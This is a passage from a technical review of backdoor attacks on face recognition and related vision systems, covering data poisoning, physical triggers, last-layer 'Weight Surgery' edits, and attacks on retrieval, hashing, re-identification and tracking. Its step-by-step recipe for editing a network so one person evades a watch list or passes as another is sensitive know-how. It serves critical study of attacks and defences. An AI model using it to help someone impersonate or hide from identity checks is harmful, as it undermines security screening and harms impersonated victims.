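The second result is the most worrying because the attack always succeeded without reducing ordinary accuracy. In the first, the paper describes the error as almost unchanged, but it rose by more than six percentage points, which makes the attack less stealthy than the paper suggests. TIP-IM, an existing method for altering photos, was about as effective on SiW, with success rates of 92% and 94%, but it left visible stripes.

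The poisoning rates are very high. Someone who contributes a few photos to a public collection could not replace half of its live faces, so the attack suits a dishonest data supplier. The attacker must also choose the spoofed picture before training, and so must know the victim in advance. Iwamatsu and colleagues did not connect the anti-spoofing models to a recognition system, so the chance of entering the victim's account is unknown.

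### What cameras and alignment do to a trigger

Most experiments add the trigger to a digital picture just before the target network receives it. Le Roux and colleagues tested complete systems by drawing the trigger on the face before detection, so the system cropped, rotated and rescaled it along with the face. These changes can destroy fine patterns. One patch, optimised pixel by pixel, made the anti-spoofing models accept 100% of spoofs when the models were tested in isolation. In the complete systems, 14.5% of spoofs with the patch passed, barely more than the 12.4% that passed without it. The much coarser ready-made glasses pattern still worked in 77.4% of cases.

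The same patch can work or fail in a complete system depending on how the extractor learned it. When Le Roux and colleagues trained IR-SE-50 with shuffled names and tested it alone, two people with the small patch always matched. In a complete system, they matched 0.6% of the time, no more often than people without the patch. After ordinary relabelling, people with the same kind of patch still matched 95.6% of the time in that system. The researchers do not explain the difference.

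Alignment can also activate a backdoor by accident. One extractor, GhostFaceNetV2 with shuffled names and the small patch, was 99.3% accurate on LFW. In a complete system, however, it matched almost every pair of strangers, with or without a trigger. The researchers suspect the cause is the grey padding that alignment adds at the edges of a rotated face. A buyer could have noticed the problem by testing the extractor alone on another benchmark, IJB-B, where it was barely better than chance.

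Light, angle and distance vary when a real camera captures a trigger. *Trembling triggers* pointed out that earlier attacks on face classifiers had used identical triggers in training and testing, whereas success in practice depends on how the classifier responds to an approximate copy. Wenger and colleagues found that blur, compression and noise did little to weaken large triggers such as sunglasses and bandanas, even when these distortions made the classifier less accurate.

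Le Roux and colleagues tested a physical trigger in a complete system. They photographed a beige sticky note from different angles and added 20 cropped pictures of it to training faces with random variations. The resulting backdoored extractor had a 100% success rate in digital tests. They then recorded ten people holding the note in front of a camera, nine times over two days. Among a little over 50 pairs of pictures, the survival rate was as high as 70%, but it dropped to about 20% when the two pictures came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more realistic because an insider would normally enrol well before anyone else used the account.

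The backdoor also depended on how the sticky note looked. It stopped working when a hand covered two of the note's sides, when somebody crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing the note made the lighting uneven. Red writing on the note didn't stop the backdoor, probably because one of the 20 training pictures showed a note with writing on it. In the same informal tests, the face generation attack worked reliably with a printed pattern, while the landmark shift attack worked only intermittently.

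The order and choice of models matter as much as the trigger. The landmark shift attack with the wave pattern has an average survival rate of 36.5%, but the rate differs greatly between the two anti-spoofing models. The stronger version of the pattern reached 83% to 93% with AENet in three systems with different extractors, while no landmark shift attack exceeded 10% with MobileNetV2.

An attacker who supplies two of the models could avoid much of this loss. If the anti-spoofing model and the extractor both had a backdoor for the same small patch, and each backdoor worked as well as it did alone in these systems, the survival rate would be about 55% (99.2% × 57.2% × 97.6%), compared with 19.7% with a backdoor in the extractor alone. The estimate is rough because Le Roux and colleagues tested only one backdoor at a time. A company that buys its whole door system from one supplier would be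 exposed to this kind of attack.

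## Can editing a trained model's last layer merge or split identities?

Anti-spoofing models reject most live faces that carry a small patch but accept about nine in ten of those without one. An attacker can avoid using a patch by editing a trained network so that it makes mistakes only about particular people. Zehavi and colleagues posted a method for this, called Weight Surgery, in January 2023 and revised their paper in June 2024. The edit changes only the last layer and takes almost no computing time.

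Weight Surgery can plant two kinds of backdoor. A merged-class backdoor makes two people's images match each other, so Ben could go through the passport gate with Anna's passport. A shattered-class backdoor makes images of one person fail to match each other, so an airport camera would not connect Anna with her photo on a watch list.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Zehavi and colleagues set their attacker tight limits. The attacker may not retrain the network, compute gradients, add neurons or touch any layer except the last. They know nothing about who else will be in the gallery or what pictures the camera will take. Without photos of bystanders, they can't check how much the edit harms ordinary recognition. (A real attacker could simply download LFW and measure it.)

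Let $\hat M(x_1,x_2)$ be 1 if the backdoored model reports a match between two photos and 0 if it doesn't, and let $D_a$ stand for all natural photos of person $a$. The average of $\hat M$ over many pairs is the share of pairs that match. A shattered-class backdoor for person $a$ should bring this share close to zero for pairs of $a$'s own photos:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2\sim D_a}\big[\hat M(x_1,x_2)\big]\approx 0$$

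A merged-class backdoor for $a$ and $b$ should bring it close to one for pairs with a photo of each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim D_a,\;x_2\sim D_b}\big[\hat M(x_1,x_2)\big]\approx 1$$

In both cases, the model should treat pairs of photos of other people as it did before the edit. None of these conditions covers a target paired with a bystander, and the merging conditions do not require the model to keep matching Anna to her own passport.

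A person on a watch list could use shattering to stay anonymous. Shattering also stops a network of street cameras from linking sightings of the same unknown person. Merging lets one person travel on another's passport. It can also provide a false alibi, because the system will misidentify an accomplice filmed across town as the person committing the crime.

All of this works with ordinary photos because normal training has already gathered Anna's photos into a narrow cone. An edit that acts on this cone therefore affects nearly every photo in which the network would recognise her. A photo outside the cone might escape the edit, but the clean network probably wouldn't have recognised her in it anyway.

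### Scattering one person's embeddings

The edit is a projection, which removes one direction from every embedding. If $x$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the projection turns an embedding $v$ into

$$P_x v=v-(v\cdot x)\,x$$

An object's shadow under a vertical light is also a projection, because it keeps the object's position on the floor but not its height.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and two photos of Anna have the embeddings (0.98, 0, 0.2) and (0.98, 0, −0.2). Their cosine is 0.92, a clear match. Anna's mean direction is the first axis. Removing that direction leaves (0, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, −0.2), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1.

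Before the edit, the large first number identified Anna, and the small third number reflected something incidental, such as the lighting. The edit deletes the first number, which the photos share. Because cosine similarity ignores vector length, the result now depends on the incidental part, even though it is small.

Shattering therefore works only if the system ignores the embeddings' lengths. The two embeddings are 0.4 apart both before and after the projection, so a system that compared raw distances, without first scaling the embeddings to length 1, would still match them.

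A short formula covers the general case. Take two embeddings of length 1 that have the same component $h$ in the removed direction. The projection leaves the difference between them unchanged but reduces the squared length of each from 1 to $1-h^2$. If $\cos$ and $\cos'$ are their cosines before and after, then

$$1-\cos'=\frac{1-\cos}{1-h^2}$$

In the example, $h^2$ is about 0.96, and $1-\cos$ rises from 0.08 to 2, the largest value it can take.

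In 512 dimensions, the incidental parts of two photos are usually roughly perpendicular and rarely point in opposite directions. If two photos of Anna have a cosine of 0.7 and perpendicular incidental parts, $h^2$ is 0.7 and $1-\cos$ rises from 0.3 to 1. The photos end up with a cosine of 0, like photos of two strangers.

The edit barely affects bystanders. If their embeddings point in random directions, $h^2$ averages 1/512. For a bystander whose two photos had a cosine of 0.7, the edit lowers it to about 0.699, which changes the match decision only if the pair was already very close to the threshold.

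Zehavi and colleagues illustrated the effect with a network that maps handwritten digits to three numbers. After they removed the mean direction of one digit, that digit's embeddings spread all the way around a circle, while the other nine digits stayed reasonably well clustered.

### Bringing two people together

A projection can also reduce the angle between two embeddings if they differ mainly in the direction it removes. This rarely happens by chance to people the attacker isn't targeting. To merge two people, the attacker removes the difference between their mean directions.

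Suppose Ben's photos lie near the second axis, at (0, 0.98, 0.2) and (0, 0.98, −0.2). A photo of Anna and a photo of Ben then have a cosine of 0.04 or −0.04. The difference between the two mean directions is (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction turns Anna's first photo into (0.49, 0.49, 0.2) and Ben's second photo into (0.49, 0.49, −0.2). Their cosine is now 0.85, high enough for a match.

The merged cone is wider than either original cone. The edit lowers the cosine between two photos of Anna from 0.92 to 0.85, so $1-\cos$ roughly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.15. The projection removes about half of each embedding's squared length but none of the incidental part, which then makes up a larger share of what remains. A merge can therefore make Anna fail to match her own passport more often. The published success rates don't measure this because they count only pairs with one photo of each person.

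The attacker can undo the widening by stretching the embeddings by √2 along (1, 1, 0), the direction that Anna and Ben now share. Their photos become (0.69, 0.69, ±0.2), and the cosine returns to 0.92.

The right factor is 1 divided by the length of the average of the two mean directions. This is √2 if the directions are perpendicular, as they nearly are for most pairs of people. If their cosine were 0.3, the average would have length 0.81 and a factor of 1.24 would be enough. A larger factor makes the merged cone narrower but distorts other people's embeddings more.

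### Writing the edit into the network

In many face networks, the last layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix $W$, and the result is the embedding. A projection is also multiplication by a matrix, so the attacker can combine the two:

1. They run photos of the target through the network and average the embeddings to get the mean direction. For a merge, they do this for both people, scale each mean to length 1, and subtract one from the other.
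2. They scale the result to length 1 to get the direction $x$, and build the projection matrix $I-xx^{\top}$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing.
3. For a merge, they add the stretch. With $m$ for the shared direction and $s$ for the factor, the matrix becomes $A=I-xx^{\top}+(s-1)\,mm^{\top}$.
4. They replace $W$ with $AW$ and save the model.

The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the network's architecture doesn't change. The edit does reduce the matrix's rank. A defender can test for this reduction, but a modified version of the attack conceals it.

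The method would be awkward to apply if a nonlinear step followed the last layer. Zehavi and colleagues point out that such steps are rare there, because ReLU, a common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, would confine embeddings to a tiny part of the space. FaceNet rescales its output after the last layer, but this operation is linear once training is over.

The backdoor is only in the last layer, so an operator who discarded that layer and trained a new one from scratch would remove it. The effect of continuing to train from the edited weights is less clear, and Zehavi and colleagues report no test of this.

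### Results on FaceNet

The experiments used two versions of FaceNet, one trained on VGGFace2 and one on CASIA-WebFace, another public face collection. The targets' photos came from a third collection, Pins Face Recognition. For the tests in the table below, Zehavi and colleagues excluded targets who also appear in LFW. They used 90% of each target's photos to compute the edit and tested the backdoor on the remaining 10%.

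The threshold was the value with the highest accuracy on nine tenths of the LFW or SLLFW pairs. Benign accuracy was measured on the remaining tenth. Each result averages 100 attacks on randomly chosen people.

| Training data | Test set | Clean accuracy | Shattering: accuracy | Shattering: success | Merging: accuracy | Merging: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
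| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

The largest loss of benign accuracy was 0.19 percentage points, or about 11 of the 6,000 test pairs, so a buyer who ran the standard test would see nothing unusual. Shattering worked at least 97.41% of the time in every setting, while merging worked between 67.52% and 94.82% of the time.

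*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) describes an earlier attack on face recognition that also altered a trained network's weights, but found the changes by trial and error. Zehavi and colleagues report that its average success rate was about 37%, compared with 94.82% for merging identities in the most similar setting. The comparison is loose because the two attacks targeted different kinds of recognition system.

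Zehavi and colleagues also tried targets they expected to be difficult. For shattering, they chose the ten celebrities with the most photos in the collection, assuming that a network would recognise them especially well. The success rates were between 97.02% and 98.31%.

For merging, they chose four pairs of people who look nothing alike:

| Merged pair | Success alone | Success with all four merges in one model |
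|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson | 98.47% | 97.91% |
| Rihanna and Jeff Bezos | 98.46% | 98.39% |
| Barack Obama and Elon Musk | 98.32% | 98.06% |
| Anthony Mackie and Margot Robbie | 98.14% | 99.07% |

All four pairs merged more reliably than the average random pair. The mean directions of almost any two people are nearly perpendicular, so an obvious difference in appearance need not make the attack harder. Zehavi and colleagues don't explain the higher rates, which may be due to tighter cones, since face collections contain many celebrities and the network may have trained on these people.

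### How many photos does the attacker need?

The experiments did not vary the number of photos, but the geometry gives a rough answer for shattering. The estimate below is an original calculation. Suppose again that any two photos of Anna have a cosine of 0.7 and that their incidental parts are perpendicular. The average of $n$ photos still contains a little of each photo's incidental part, so it points slightly away from Anna's true mean direction. A new photo of her has a squared component in the estimated direction of

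$$h^2=\frac{0.7^2}{0.7+0.3/n}$$

After the projection, two new photos have a cosine of $(0.7-h^2)/(1-h^2)$. This is 0.09 with ten photos, 0.23 with three and 0.41 with one. FaceNet's example threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, so a handful of photos from social media should be enough to hide someone, and even a single photo might be just enough. Real photos of one person often share a pose or a camera, which would make the estimate worse than it is in this calculation.

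### Why a stricter threshold weakens merging

Merging succeeded less often on SLLFW, whose lookalikes require a stricter threshold than the strangers in LFW. Zehavi and colleagues attribute this to the wider merged cone, which puts more pairs on the wrong side of a strict threshold.

The formula for projections shows how large this effect can be without the stretch. If two photos of the same person have a cosine of 0.7, and a merge removes half of the component they share, then $h^2$ is 0.35 and $1-\cos$ rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or 0.46. A photo of Anna and a photo of Ben then have a cosine of 0.54, so they match at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.6. Before the edit, two photos of Anna would have passed both thresholds.

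More generally, a merge without the stretch works at a threshold $\tau$ only for photos whose usual cosine with others of the same person is at least

$$\frac{2\tau}{1+\tau}$$

This is 0.62 for a threshold of 0.45 and 0.75 for a threshold of 0.6.

In this idealised geometry, a stretch by √2 would cancel the widening. Zehavi and colleagues do not state whether they applied this stretch in their merging results. If they did, real embeddings must differ considerably from the ideal; otherwise, the SLLFW figures understate what the attack can do. A stretch by 2 instead of √2 would raise the cosine in the example from 0.54 to 0.82, so a strict threshold may offer less protection than the table suggests. The paper gives no success rates for different stretch factors.

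Shattering works better with a stricter threshold, because any remaining similarity between two photos of the target is less likely to count as a match. Its success rate rose from 97.41% on LFW to 99.48% on SLLFW with the same network. Part of this increase may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a clean model also rejects more genuine pairs when the threshold is stricter.

A passport gate probably needs a stricter threshold than the LFW test, which weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. Frontex wants at most one false match in a thousand. At a gate, merging would therefore probably succeed less than 94.82% of the time, unless the attacker used a stronger stretch.

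### Hiding takes more luck than impersonation

The success rates are for single pairs of photos, which makes the two backdoors look more alike than they would be in use. A traveller with somebody else's passport needs only one match and can usually try again, while someone hiding from a watch list has to avoid a match in every comparison.

Suppose an airport camera takes ten usable pictures of a person as they walk past, and the watch list contains three photos of them. That makes 30 comparisons. At a success rate of 97.41%, the chance that at least one of them produces a match would be

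$$1-0.9741^{30}\approx 0.54$$

if the comparisons were independent. In practice they are not, because pictures taken seconds apart are much alike, so the real risk is probably lower. Still, a shattered-class backdoor offers much better protection against a single check at a gate than against a day of surveillance. An operator could also make hiding harder by keeping several varied photos of each person on the list.

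### Several backdoors in one model

Different attackers could edit the same public model one after another without knowing of each other. Each would treat the model as clean, compute mean directions from its current embeddings and apply the method as usual. Backdoors planted by training are less likely to coexist, because networks tend to lose old behaviour when trained on new data.

To test this, Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one model. Success rates ranged from 96.39% to 97.81%, at most 1.01 percentage points below those for the same people in separate models. Benign accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. In another model, they merged all four mismatched pairs (last column of the earlier table). Benign accuracy fell to 98.98%, and no pair's success rate dropped by more than 0.56 points.

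The backdoors hardly interfere with each other because later edits cannot easily reverse earlier ones. Once an edit has removed Anna's mean direction, no embedding has any component in that direction. The next attacker works within the remaining directions, so their edit does not restore the removed one. A merge is just as durable because it makes Anna's and Ben's mean directions equal, and multiplying two equal vectors by the same matrix keeps them equal.

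Attackers who target the same person can still interfere with each other. If one attacker has already shattered Anna, her photos no longer have a meaningful mean direction, so a later attempt to merge her with Ben should fail. If one attacker merges Anna with Ben and another merges Anna with Carla, all three mean directions coincide, so Ben also passes as Carla, which neither attacker intended. Zehavi and colleagues tested only edits with different targets, so these two cases are predictions from the geometry.

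Each edit also removes part of other people's embeddings. If embeddings were evenly spread, ten projections would remove about 2% of a bystander's squared length, and the cosine between a pair of photos would fall only from 0.7 to 0.694. The measured loss of accuracy was larger than this suggests. The ten shattering backdoors lowered accuracy by 0.48 points when they were all in one model, compared with a total of 0.28 points when planted one at a time. Projecting out ten directions also removes every combination of them, so a bystander can lose a good deal of their embedding's length if their cone lies near such a combination.

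The attack is therefore better suited to a few targets than to many. In *WIP*, a study of a check that compares two layers, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) likewise found that FaceNet's accuracy falls as the number of edited people grows.

### Do other networks behave in the same way?

The original experiments used one network design. *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on several leading pre-trained systems. It found that their embeddings lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space, which makes Weight Surgery less effective. Bowditch names the open-source networks FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace as examples with this structure.

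The effect on bystanders depends on how many dimensions the embeddings fill. If they filled only 50 of the 512 (a figure chosen for illustration), each projection would remove about 2% of a bystander's squared length instead of 0.2%, and ten projections would remove about 20%. One backdoor would still be hard to notice, but a long series would use up the directions that the network needs to tell people apart.

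The protection seems to work mainly against many backdoors in the same model. When Bowditch and colleagues installed backdoors in ArcFace one after another, its benign accuracy dropped sharply and then unexpectedly recovered.

The geometry may explain this result, although that is only a conjecture. Each edit removes part of the small subspace that contains most of the variation. When only one or two of its directions remain, they dominate every comparison, and the network can barely tell people apart. Once those are removed too, comparisons depend on the many directions outside the subspace, which vary little and contributed little before. Because cosine similarity ignores length, these directions now count fully, and they may hold enough information to distinguish most faces.

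Bowditch and colleagues propose a modified method that avoids the sharp drop and allows far more backdoors in one model while keeping benign accuracy high. They therefore describe the structure of the embeddings as a weak defence. It may be no defence at all against somebody who wants to hide one person or share one passport, since a single edit reduces accuracy for other people only slightly, even in a small subspace.

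No one seems to have tested Weight Surgery in a complete system with a face detector and an anti-spoofing check. The target's bare face should pass both as easily as anyone else's, so they should block this attack much less often than they block wearable patches. The attack's success would depend mostly on the operator's threshold and on how closely the camera's pictures resemble the photos the attacker used. The method might also work on voices, because speaker verification systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity too, but there appears to be no published test of this either.

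## Do the same attacks work on image retrieval, re-identification and tracking?

An image search engine compares a query picture with every item in a database and ranks the items by similarity. It usually applies no threshold, so an attacker only needs the chosen items to score higher than the rest. A backdoor too weak to get someone through a passport gate can therefore still put those items at the top of the search results.

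### Success without a threshold

Suppose a database contains three pictures of horses and two of boats. The attacker wants any horse picture with a trigger on it to return boats.

| Database item | Cosine with the clean query | Cosine with the triggered query |
|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Horse 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Horse 3 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Boat 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Boat 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

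Neither boat reaches FaceNet's example threshold of 0.45, so this attack would fail in verification, but the two boats rank first and second in the search. Conversely, a boat with a cosine of 0.50 would pass the threshold, but nobody would see it in the search results if twenty horses scored 0.60.

Researchers usually score a ranking by its average precision. If the $R$ relevant items appear at ranks $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_R$, it is

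$$AP=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Researchers measure an attack by treating the items the attacker wants retrieved as the relevant ones. The two boats start at ranks 4 and 5, which gives an average precision of (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.325. The trigger moves them to ranks 1 and 2, which raises it to (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1. The average over many queries is the targeted mean average precision, or t-mAP. Some papers label it "attack success rate", although it isn't the share of attacks that succeed. It should be compared with a baseline, because randomly ordering a large database already gives a score roughly equal to the target items' share of the database.

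The last-layer edits of Zehavi and colleagues should also work on searches, and merging should become easier. Even if a merge leaves Ben's photos too far from Anna's for a strict threshold, they are about as close to hers as her own photos are to one another, so a search for Anna would return both. After shattering, her photos would rank like those of strangers, so in a database of 10,000 photos, each would have about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the top ten. These predictions are based on the geometry, not on measurements.

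The closest thing to a master face in image retrieval would be a database item that appears in everybody's results. It would not be a direct equivalent, because a list of ten results has room for only ten items. The item would not have to be very similar to any query, but it would still rank below the genuine matches.

### Labels, distances and privacy

When a network is trained with the triplet loss, labels only determine which pictures are positives and which are negatives. If the attacker adds the trigger to a photo of Ben and relabels it as Carla, training moves its embedding toward those of Carla's photos. This helps the attacker in a search only if the database includes Carla or somebody with a similar embedding.

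Relabelling suits a privacy backdoor even less. The owner of a photo adds the trigger so that searches do not find the photo, and no target class means "similar to nothing". Random labels may make the triggered photos cluster together, as shuffled names did in face recognition, so that a search with one finds the others.

A trainer could instead act on the distances, for example by swapping the positive and the negative whenever the anchor carries the trigger. In the first toy example, the squared distances were 0.08 to the same person and 2.00 to the stranger. The swap raises the loss from zero to 2.00 − 0.08 + 0.2 = 2.12, so training pushes the triggered photo away from other photos of the same person.

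Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Retrieval Violations With Privacy-Preserving Backdoor Learning*, use backdoors to protect privacy in searches between different kinds of data, such as images and text. This kind of protection works only if the search engine uses a model that contains the backdoor, so someone with a clean model would find protected photos as usual.

### Searching between images and text

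A cross-modal search engine finds captions for a picture or pictures for a caption. One network embeds images, another embeds text, and training places the embeddings of a picture and its description close together. *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attacks such systems by poisoning their training data, without controlling the training process.

They hide the trigger in the parts of a picture that matter most to its caption:

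1. An object detector finds the objects in the picture. The attacker masks each one in turn and measures the similarity between the masked picture and the caption, using CLIP, a public image–text model. The objects whose removal lowers the similarity most become the carriers, up to 30% of the picture's area.
2. The attacker puts a visible patch on a copy of the picture and computes the copy's embedding.
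3. A generator network makes faint changes to the original, mostly within the chosen objects, so that its embedding approaches that of the patched copy. The picture still looks almost unchanged.
4. The attacker gives the altered picture the target label and adds it to the training data.

For captions, the attacker replaces up to 40% of the words with alternatives from a language model. The replacements are chosen to bring the caption's embedding close to that of a copy full of rare words. Zhang and colleagues describe the new captions as consistent in meaning with the originals, but in one of their examples "another animal in a field" becomes "another bull in a courtyard", which a person checking captions against pictures could notice.

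The table shows results at a 5% poisoning rate. The ordinary score is the mean average precision on clean queries in both directions. The obvious triggers are a visible patch for images and a rare word for text.

| Triggered query and dataset | Ordinary score, clean model | Ordinary score, BadCM | t-mAP, BadCM | t-mAP, obvious trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, NUS-WIDE | 79.9% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
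| Image, MS-COCO | 88.1% | 88.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| Image, IAPR-TC | 67.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Text, MS-COCO | 88.1% | 88.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Text, IAPR-TC | 67.6% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

Hiding the trigger barely weakens the attack in images but weakens it by 12 to 14 points in text. Choosing the objects carefully adds little to the attack's strength. On MS-COCO, the same kind of change in randomly chosen regions still reached 69.2%.

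The t-mAP was higher for target labels with more pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to networks learning to imitate common labels more easily. Part of the effect may come from the measure, because common labels score higher even when the pictures are ranked at random. They report no t-mAP for a clean model, so the table overstates the backdoor's effect by an unknown amount.

These searches use the same labels in training and testing, so the attack is closer to BadNets than to the open-set attacks on faces. The attack does not show that an attacker could direct a search to a person or object missing from the training data.

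### Embeddings cut down to short codes

Deep hashing makes large searches faster by keeping only the sign of each number in an embedding. A 64-bit code takes up eight bytes, compared with about 2,000 for 512 ordinary numbers. With $K$ for the number of bits and codes $c_q$ and $c_i$ made up of 1s and −1s, the system ranks items by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ:

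$$d_H(c_q,c_i)=\frac{K-c_q\cdot c_i}{2}$$

Every code has Euclidean norm $\sqrt K$, so two codes at Hamming distance $d_H$ have a cosine of $1-2d_H/K$, and ranking by Hamming distance is the same as ranking by cosine. For example, two 64-bit codes that differ in 16 places have a cosine of 0.5. Rounding to signs can help an attacker, because a triggered image with the right signs gets exactly the target's code even if its unrounded values are some distance from the target's.

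Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DarkHash*, consider an attacker who downloads a trained hashing model, plants a backdoor and republishes it, without access to any of the original training data. The attacker collects 2,000 unrelated pictures, adds a small coloured square to 10% of them, and picks one class among them as a stand-in target. They then freeze the model's convolutional layers and fine-tune the rest with three loss terms:

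- The first keeps the output for each clean picture close to the original model's output.
- The second moves each triggered picture toward the average output for the stand-in class.
- The third compares how similar the triggered pictures are to their neighbours with how similar the target outputs are to theirs, and brings the two patterns into line. Its purpose is to fill the whole list of results with the target class, not just the first place.

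The average t-mAP was 80.2% across 120 combinations of datasets, networks, hashing methods and code lengths. In 30 of these, both the attacker's pictures and the model's data came from ImageNet, a large public collection. Averaging the published results separately gives 87% for those 30 and 78% for the other 90. When the attacker's pictures come from CIFAR10, a collection of tiny images, the average over all combinations falls to about 70%.

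The attack's main weakness is that the attacker doesn't choose the real target. The attacker doesn't know the model's classes, so they train the trigger to lead to one place in the embedding space and find out later which class is there. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 test pictures through the finished model, used the first result for each to identify the target class, and then measured the t-mAP for that class. In a database of people, the attacker would learn whom the trigger retrieves only after trying it. The paper mentions face data as a reason for attacking without the training set, but none of its four datasets involves telling one person from another.

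The effect on ordinary searches also varies more than the paper's summary suggests. The score on these searches fell only from 78.6% to 76.4% with one network on CIFAR10, but from 74.4% to 46.1% with another on ImageNet using 16-bit codes. A buyer who knew the original model's score would notice the second drop immediately.

### Finding a person across cameras

Person re-identification means finding the same person in pictures from several cameras, usually by the whole body. Like a passport gate, a re-identification system handles people who were not in its training data, but it returns a ranked list, as an image search does.

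The attack in *DiffPhysBA* (2024) makes the network mistake anyone who carries the trigger for one target person, as in the all-to-one attacks on faces. Impersonation succeeds if pictures of the target appear among the top results for the attacker's picture. *DiffPhysBA* also considers escape attacks, in which the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised. Escape is harder, as it is with a watch list. If the database contains four pictures of the attacker and an officer looks at the first ten results, all four have to rank below tenth.

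A fixed trigger lets an attacker impersonate only one person or a few similar people. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) instead generates a new trigger for each target, including people outside the training set. The attacker can therefore choose a victim after the network is trained, which neither BadNets nor DarkHash allows. The trigger has to carry information about the victim, and the backdoored network has to learn to extract it. The method might also let an attacker impersonate Anna at the passport gate, but the experiments cover only re-identification.

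### Following an object through a video

A Siamese tracker compares a picture of an object from the first frame of a video with regions of each new frame. It ranks the regions by similarity and draws a box around the top one. A trigger misleads the tracker by scoring higher than the real object, even if both scores are low.

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, plant such a trigger through the training videos alone. (The first author is not the Gu of BadNets.) They want to control the tracker's box, by making it grow, shrink, stay still or move along a chosen path. They compare two ways of poisoning the data:

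- In the dirty-label setting, the attacker adds a pattern to a frame and moves the recorded position of the object to the pattern. The tracker learns directly that the pattern is the thing to follow.
- In the clean-label setting, the attacker puts the pattern on the real object and leaves the recorded position alone. The tracker learns the pattern as part of the object's appearance, and later follows the pattern even without the object.

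The attacker can poison random frames from many videos or every frame of selected videos. The table gives the slope of the tracker's path under the box-moving attack at its strongest setting. A higher slope means the box moves more in the way the attacker wants.

| Tracker and test videos | No backdoor | Random frames, dirty-label | Random frames, clean-label | Whole videos, dirty-label | Whole videos, clean-label |
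|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC++, GOT-10k | 0.059 | 0.276 | 0.150 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| SiamFC++, OTB100 | 0.032 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.324 | 0.326 |
| SiamRPN++, OTB100 | 0.032 | 0.260 | 0.048 | 0.288 | 0.216 |

The table omits SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k because the published slopes for random frames and whole videos are identical at every strength of movement, which looks like a copying error.

When the attacker poisons random frames, the clean-label attack is much weaker than the dirty-label one and hardly works on SiamRPN++. Poisoning whole videos instead closes the gap on SiamFC++ and narrows it on SiamRPN++. Le Roux and colleagues found a similar gap between clean-label and dirty-label attacks for small patches on faces.

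This may be because a Siamese tracker learns from pairs of frames from the same video. If the attacker poisons 10% of all frames at random, both frames of a pair carry the pattern only 1% of the time. If the attacker poisons every frame in 10% of the videos, both frames carry it 10% of the time, so the tracker gets ten times as many chances to learn that one copy of the pattern matches another. The dirty-label attack depends less on such pairs because the false position already points to the pattern.

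Poisoning whole videos is also more natural for an attacker who contributes footage to a public collection. If the labels are clean, anyone who checked the recorded positions would find them all correct, and would have to suspect the pattern itself to detect the attack.

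## How do symmetric and one-directional backdoors differ?

The attack in the image search example is one-directional, because a horse picture with a trigger returns boats but a boat picture does not return horses. Merging two people by editing a network's last layer is symmetric, so if Ben can go through the passport gate with Anna's passport, Anna can also go through with Ben's.

Zehavi and colleagues contrast this with two earlier attacks in which the attacker chooses an impostor and a victim and tries only to make the impostor pass as the victim. They attribute the difference to the models attacked. A similarity model treats its two inputs alike, whereas Dumford and Scheirer attacked a system that compares each photo with a class average, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Poisoning*, attacked a classifier. This explanation fits the classifier well but fits the class-average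 system poorly.

### Symmetric scores and symmetric attacks

"Symmetric" can describe the score, the two people or the way the system handles their photos:

- A score is symmetric if swapping the two photos leaves it unchanged. Cosine similarity has this property, and so does a learned comparison head that uses absolute differences.
- A backdoor is symmetric if each of two people passes as the other.
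- A system treats probe and template alike if both are single photos of the same kind and go through the same network. A passport gate comes close to this. A bank that averages several recordings at enrolment does not.

A symmetric score does not by itself make a backdoor symmetric, but it does if the system also treats probe and template alike. Let $M(x,y)$ be 1 if photos $x$ and $y$ match and 0 if they don't, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ stand for all photos of Anna and Ben. Then

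$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\;y\sim D_B}\big[M(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\;y\sim D_B}\big[M(y,x)\big]$$

If a system's score doesn't depend on the order of the photos, and probes don't differ from templates, Anna passes as Ben as often as Ben passes as Anna. Any backdoor that works on ordinary photos in such a system works equally well in both directions, whatever the attacker intended. A one-directional backdoor therefore needs either a score that depends on photo order or some difference between probes and templates.

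A trigger that only the impostor wears is such a difference. In the earlier toy example of a physical trigger, the victim's embedding is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1), and Ben's with the trigger is (0.95, 0.32). If the victim is Anna and both people enrolled without the trigger, the cosines are as follows:

| Probe | Anna's template | Ben's template |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.00 | 0.00 |
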